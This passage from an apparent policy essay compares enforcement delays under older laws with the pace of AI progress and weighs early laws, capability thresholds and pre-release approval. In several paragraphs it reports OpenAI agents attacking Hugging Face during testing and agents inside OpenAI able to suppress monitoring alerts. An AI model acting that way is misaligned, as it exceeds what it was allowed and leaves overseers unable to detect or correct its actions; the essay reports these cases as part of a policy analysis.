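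The table could be too pessimistic. The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models, which would turn 31 months into 43 instead of 62. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

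Assuming a constant pace could also be too optimistic, since METR found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found in April strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models.

Another way to convert the lags is to estimate how much METR's time horizon would grow over them. The time horizon is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. At that rate the horizon would grow 13-fold in 13 months and about 460-fold in 31. It would grow more than 260,000-fold in 63 months, but that is too far to extrapolate the trend. If doublings slowed to seven months, a possibility the post considers, the growth would be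 about 4-fold in 13 months and 22-fold in 31.

These measures are also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that its model Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the estimate and finds it consistent with other evidence. The estimate relies on one company's data and could easily be wrong by a year or two. But even if near-full automation came two years later than Todd expects, a regulator on HIPAA's timetable would still not have issued a fine by then.

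### Whether the older laws are a fair guide

Having fewer organizations to regulate does not necessarily make enforcement much quicker. HIPAA covers hundreds of thousands of doctors, hospitals and insurers, while only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. But under the GDPR, the cases against the largest companies were the slowest. Ireland's regulator closed ordinary complaints in 5.5 months on average but took 43 months on its case about TikTok's data transfers.

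Meta's experience helps to separate the effect of the number of companies on enforcement speed from other causes. The Facebook advertising case under the GDPR took 55 months from complaint to decision. The Commission fined Meta under the Digital Markets Act, over closely related conduct, after 13 months. The Digital Markets Act requires consent before a gatekeeper combines personal data across its services, whereas the GDPR left authorities to argue over whether a contract could replace consent. The Commission also didn't need the agreement of dozens of other regulators. Part of the difference arose because the Commission's case came later and benefited from the years privacy authorities had already spent on the subject.

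Some duties on AI developers are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a provider has published a summary of its training data, but whether it has done enough to reduce a serious risk is a matter of judgment, and the company will know more about it than the regulator. The Commission may therefore enforce the paperwork duties as quickly as the Digital Markets Act has been enforced, and the safety duties as slowly as the GDPR.

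Late fines do less good for AI than for privacy. Amazon eventually began to ask for consent, which helps every user from then on. By the time a developer is fined for a dangerous model, it will probably have replaced that model several times. If the harm was catastrophic, the fine can't repair it, and the company may not have enough money to pay for it. Polinsky and Shavell's model of deterrence breaks down when a company can't pay for the harm it causes.

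Delay may not make AI fines cheaper, though. The AI Act caps a fine at 3% of the preceding year's turnover. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion in 2026 and doubles it every year. The maximum fine would be €600 million in 2027 and €2.4 billion in 2029. A company that expects such growth saves no money by stalling, but it can continue the disputed practice in the meantime.

### The case for legislating early

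The main argument for passing laws early is that a regulator takes years to become useful. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes this argument and contrasts the $10 million budget of the new US AI Safety Institute with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The enforcement record of older laws supports the argument. The FTC, which had decades of experience when COPPA took effect, obtained penalties in 12 months, while OCR, which was new to privacy, took 63 months.

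The Commission could first fine a model provider 24 months after the AI Act entered into force. Adding the lags of 13 and 31 months between fining powers and a first fine gives a total of 37 to 55 months. A similar law that entered into force in January 2027 would lead to its first fine between February 2030 and August 2031. Legislators who want enforcement to work by 2030 have little time to pass such a law.

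An early law can also produce the evidence that a later one needs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon can entrench bad policy and acting too late can leave society exposed. It presents California's SB 53 as a way out, because the law lets developers design their own safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence and lets the state verify it. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

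The first three to six months of enforcement "are likely to set the tone ...", Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares. OCR's history fits that warning, since its early reliance on advice lasted five years. Ireland's authority, however, became much tougher after a gentle start.

Early laws also often regulate the wrong thing. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them only after ChatGPT appeared. The COPPA rule likewise depended on parental-consent technology that did not arrive. Supporters of early laws reply that legislatures can amend a bad rule, and that the regulator's staff and procedures will remain useful when they do.

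### The case for waiting

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, society can easily change its course but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma. Those who favor waiting to regulate put more weight on the early lack of knowledge.

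In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a strong argument against restricting AI development in advance. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when technology changes quickly. They think governments would therefore have time to learn, and should focus on reducing their uncertainty and making society more resilient.

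Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is also cautious about new rules and generally prefers applying existing ones to each industry. He asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the process of building AI, would prohibit. An engineer might use a coding agent to tidy a training pipeline, or let an agent run experiments and select the best results. He doubts anyone could enforce such a ban until the law defines which of these counts.

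California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives this position some support because it relies on laws much older than AI agents. But the state could act only after the attack, and only because the victim noticed it. The argument from slow adoption also doesn't apply to dangers inside the laboratories. A developer can use a new model for research on the day it finishes training, even if hospitals take ten years to adopt it.

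Collingridge himself did not recommend waiting. He wanted societies to prefer decisions that they could easily correct later. Whether an early AI law meets that standard depends on how quickly legislatures fix their mistakes, and the older laws suggest that it depends on the kind of mistake:

| Correction | Direction | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboat inspection, 1838 law to 1852 law | Stricter | 14 years |
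| HIPAA penalty caps, 1996 statute to 2009 act | Stricter | 13 years |
| GDPR case deadlines, 2018 compliance date to 2027 | Stricter | 9 years |
| Illinois biometric damages, 2023 ruling to 2024 amendment | Looser | Under 2 years |
| AI Act high-risk rules, November 2025 proposal to August 2026 deadline | Looser | Under 9 months |

The comparison is rough because the intervals for the stricter laws include years when people were still discovering the problem. But Stigler's theory predicts this difference, since companies feel the cost of a strict rule at once, while the public barely notices a weak one. If the pattern holds, legislatures can expect a rule that is too strict to be corrected faster than one that is too lenient. A strict rule can still do damage in the meantime, and some of it will be invisible, as when companies kept features out of Illinois without facing a lawsuit.

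### Rules that take effect at a threshold

A legislature can also pass a rule now and let it take effect only when AI reaches a stated level. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could help an amateur make a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to protect it against theft and misuse, or stop. Developers who doubt that such a model is near should expect to give up little by making the commitment, and those who expect it soon have a reason to want the commitment. Bengio and colleagues also favour requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches set milestones and relax if progress slows.

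Choosing what to measure is difficult. Computing power is the usual choice, because a developer can count it before training begins. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Fourteen months after the governor signed it, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic could still be covered, because SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold, but the duties tied to each new frontier model would not apply to models below it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, concludes more broadly that proposals to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters are in trouble.

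OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss instead, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Laboratories would adopt common limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the discussion but objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that limits on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback on their work.

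A rule could instead depend on how much AI contributes to AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed reporting that share, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures are more closely tied to the danger, but the company holds all the data.

Anthropic has already tested such a threshold in its own safety policy. In the public version of an August 2026 document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version described a factor above two as "plausible", and that METR derived 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models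 of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, citing the models it expected rather than those it had.

If METR's suspicion is correct, almost four months passed between the crossing and the declaration, even though outside evaluators had unusual access and the company had written the rule itself. A developer facing heavy legal duties at the threshold would have more reason to delay the declaration. At the pace METR estimated, four months brings as much progress as eight months did earlier.

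Some proposals base the threshold on the level of danger. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Washington would let the government stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). This protects developers from arbitrary orders, but the government would have to prove in court that a system it may not understand was about to cause a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody, would probably not have qualified.

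Defenders of thresholds can answer some of these objections by combining several measures, so that a developer would have to game all of them. A rule could also take effect when a model reaches the threshold or on 1 January 2029, whichever comes first, so that a disputed measurement could not delay it past that date. A legislature could recruit inspectors and give them access to the laboratories at once, and apply the threshold only to the costly duties on developers. Otherwise the regulator would start its first years of learning when danger was already close.

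### Ways to shorten the lag

Some delays come from choices in the law itself, which a legislature can make differently. The table sets out seven such choices.

| Choice | What it speeds up | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in post before the compliance date | The first investigations | Experienced enforcers (Austria, the FTC) fined within a year | Salaries before there are cases |
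| Penalty powers from the first day | The first fine | Up to 35 months lost under HIPAA, almost five years in Slovenia | Fines before companies understand the rule |
| Compulsory incident reports | Detection | Breach reports led to 79% of OCR's money in 2024 | Under-reporting, and many trivial reports |
| Several enforcers | The first lawsuit | Illinois sued after 6.5 years, Texas after 20 | Conflicting demands and duplicate cases |
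| Case deadlines | The investigation | A limit would have cut 11–23 months from the Facebook case | Hurried or early closures |
| Payment during appeal | Collection | The Commission held guarantees for Google's whole Android fine, Ireland nothing for €4 billion | Small companies may fail over a wrongful fine |
| Orders to stop | The end of the harm | A US order to block calls cut one scam by 99% | Large losses if the order is wrong |

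A legislature can give a regulator penalty powers from the first day at almost no public cost, so that it isn't limited to giving advice. The regulator can still advise companies, as the FTC did with its warning letters. This answers the usual objection that companies need time to learn the rules.

Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to recruit enough people who understand AI systems, and mentions a proposal to rely on private testing firms instead. He worries that these firms would behave like the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies to rate the banks' own securities. The trial in Gujarat suggests a remedy, since auditors there reported far more honestly once researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a common pool.

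Incident reporting works only if someone is required to report and someone reads the reports. Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Italian MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on others' models. Insiders may become more important as models improve. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI had found agents inside the company able to suppress monitoring alerts, so a developer may not learn of every incident.

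The proposals in Washington differ on who should enforce the rules. Anthropic's draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Companies would face a single set of demands, but enforcement would depend on one department's willingness to act, as it did for twenty years under the Texas biometric law. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the same department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation could cost up to $91 million over a year, which is modest for the largest developers, but the penalty discourages delay because it grows while a company disputes the violation.

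Requiring companies to pay fines while they appeal would not make regulators issue their first fine any sooner. Daily penalties and interest on unpaid fines also discourage weak appeals, and they put less strain on a small company that wins its appeal.

Orders to stop are the only item on the list that can take effect as fast as AI develops. Regulators have issued them quickly where the law did not require them to prove a violation first. American aviation officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash in March 2019, well before anyone had established who was at fault. But courts can suspend such orders, as Ireland's did with the ban on TikTok's data transfers. Courts are likely to be as cautious about an order against a leading AI model, because the developer's losses would be immediate and the danger would be disputed.

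### Approval before release

All these choices mean the regulator acts only after the conduct has happened. By contrast, a manufacturer can't sell a new drug or airliner until the regulator has approved it. Delay then holds up the company's sales, so it has a strong reason to submit its evidence promptly.

| | Fines after the fact | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence | The regulator | The company |
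| Who loses from delay | The public | The company and its customers |
| Who bears the cost | Companies that the regulator catches | Every company, including careful ones |
| The typical mistake | Harm continues for years | A useful product arrives late |
| How companies push back | Appeals | Pressure for faster or lighter review |

The thalidomide case shows the strength of requiring approval before sale, because the regulator did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous, as one seeking a fine would have. The drug's American distributor applied to sell it in 1960, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. The company withdrew the application in March 1962, after doctors elsewhere had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. The United States had 17 known cases, mostly from trial samples and foreign supplies.

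Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs. Patients who die because a good drug came late seldom know it, so a regulator hears far more about the bad drugs it approved than about the good ones it delayed. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund reviewers, in exchange for target dates for review decisions. Review times for standard drugs roughly halved by 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office, but the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from about 3% to about 5%.

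The reliability of an approval also depends on the regulator's expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees before certifying the aircraft in 2017, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator with few specialists would also be tempted to rely on the developers' staff, and its approval might then give the public more confidence than the review justified.

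Slow approval is a bigger problem for AI than for medicine. A standard drug review takes about ten months. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.5 months, a model that waited that long would reach the public when the best unreleased models could handle tasks about seven times as long. Developers in countries without an approval rule would gain ground, and so would anyone using freely downloadable models.

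An approval rule tied to release would also miss the models that worry safety researchers most. OpenAI was testing unreleased models when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic uses its newest models for research before releasing them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has therefore proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, with mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report.

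The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. His suspicion is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation, since established companies can often bear the cost of a rule more easily than newcomers. But a company's motive to support a rule doesn't prove capture, and a pause on the most advanced models would bind Anthropic and its closest rivals before any start-up. Audits and assessments are more likely than a pause to burden smaller companies, unless the law exempts those companies.

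A pause is a far stronger incentive than a fine. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would earn its developer €10 million a day more than the old one. A 75-day pause would then cost the developer €750 million for certain. If the maximum fine is €1.2 billion and a violator has a one-in-twenty chance of paying it, the expected fine is €60 million, less than a tenth of the cost of the pause. The pause also falls on developers that have done nothing wrong, so they are likely to fight it harder than any system of fines.

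Lorica considers short delays for safety tests a reasonable compromise, but is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model may assist with internal research. Ordinary customers would not give the model access to a laboratory's training systems, so their experience might reveal little about the risks of using it for internal research.

Merger law uses a version of the pause that limits how long a slow regulator can delay a company. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, normally for 30 days, and may go ahead if the government does not object. American drug law worked similarly before 1962, when an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. Kelsey kept the thalidomide application from taking effect by finding it incomplete each time. With a less stubborn or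 more overworked reviewer, the deadline would have passed and the company could have sold the drug legally.
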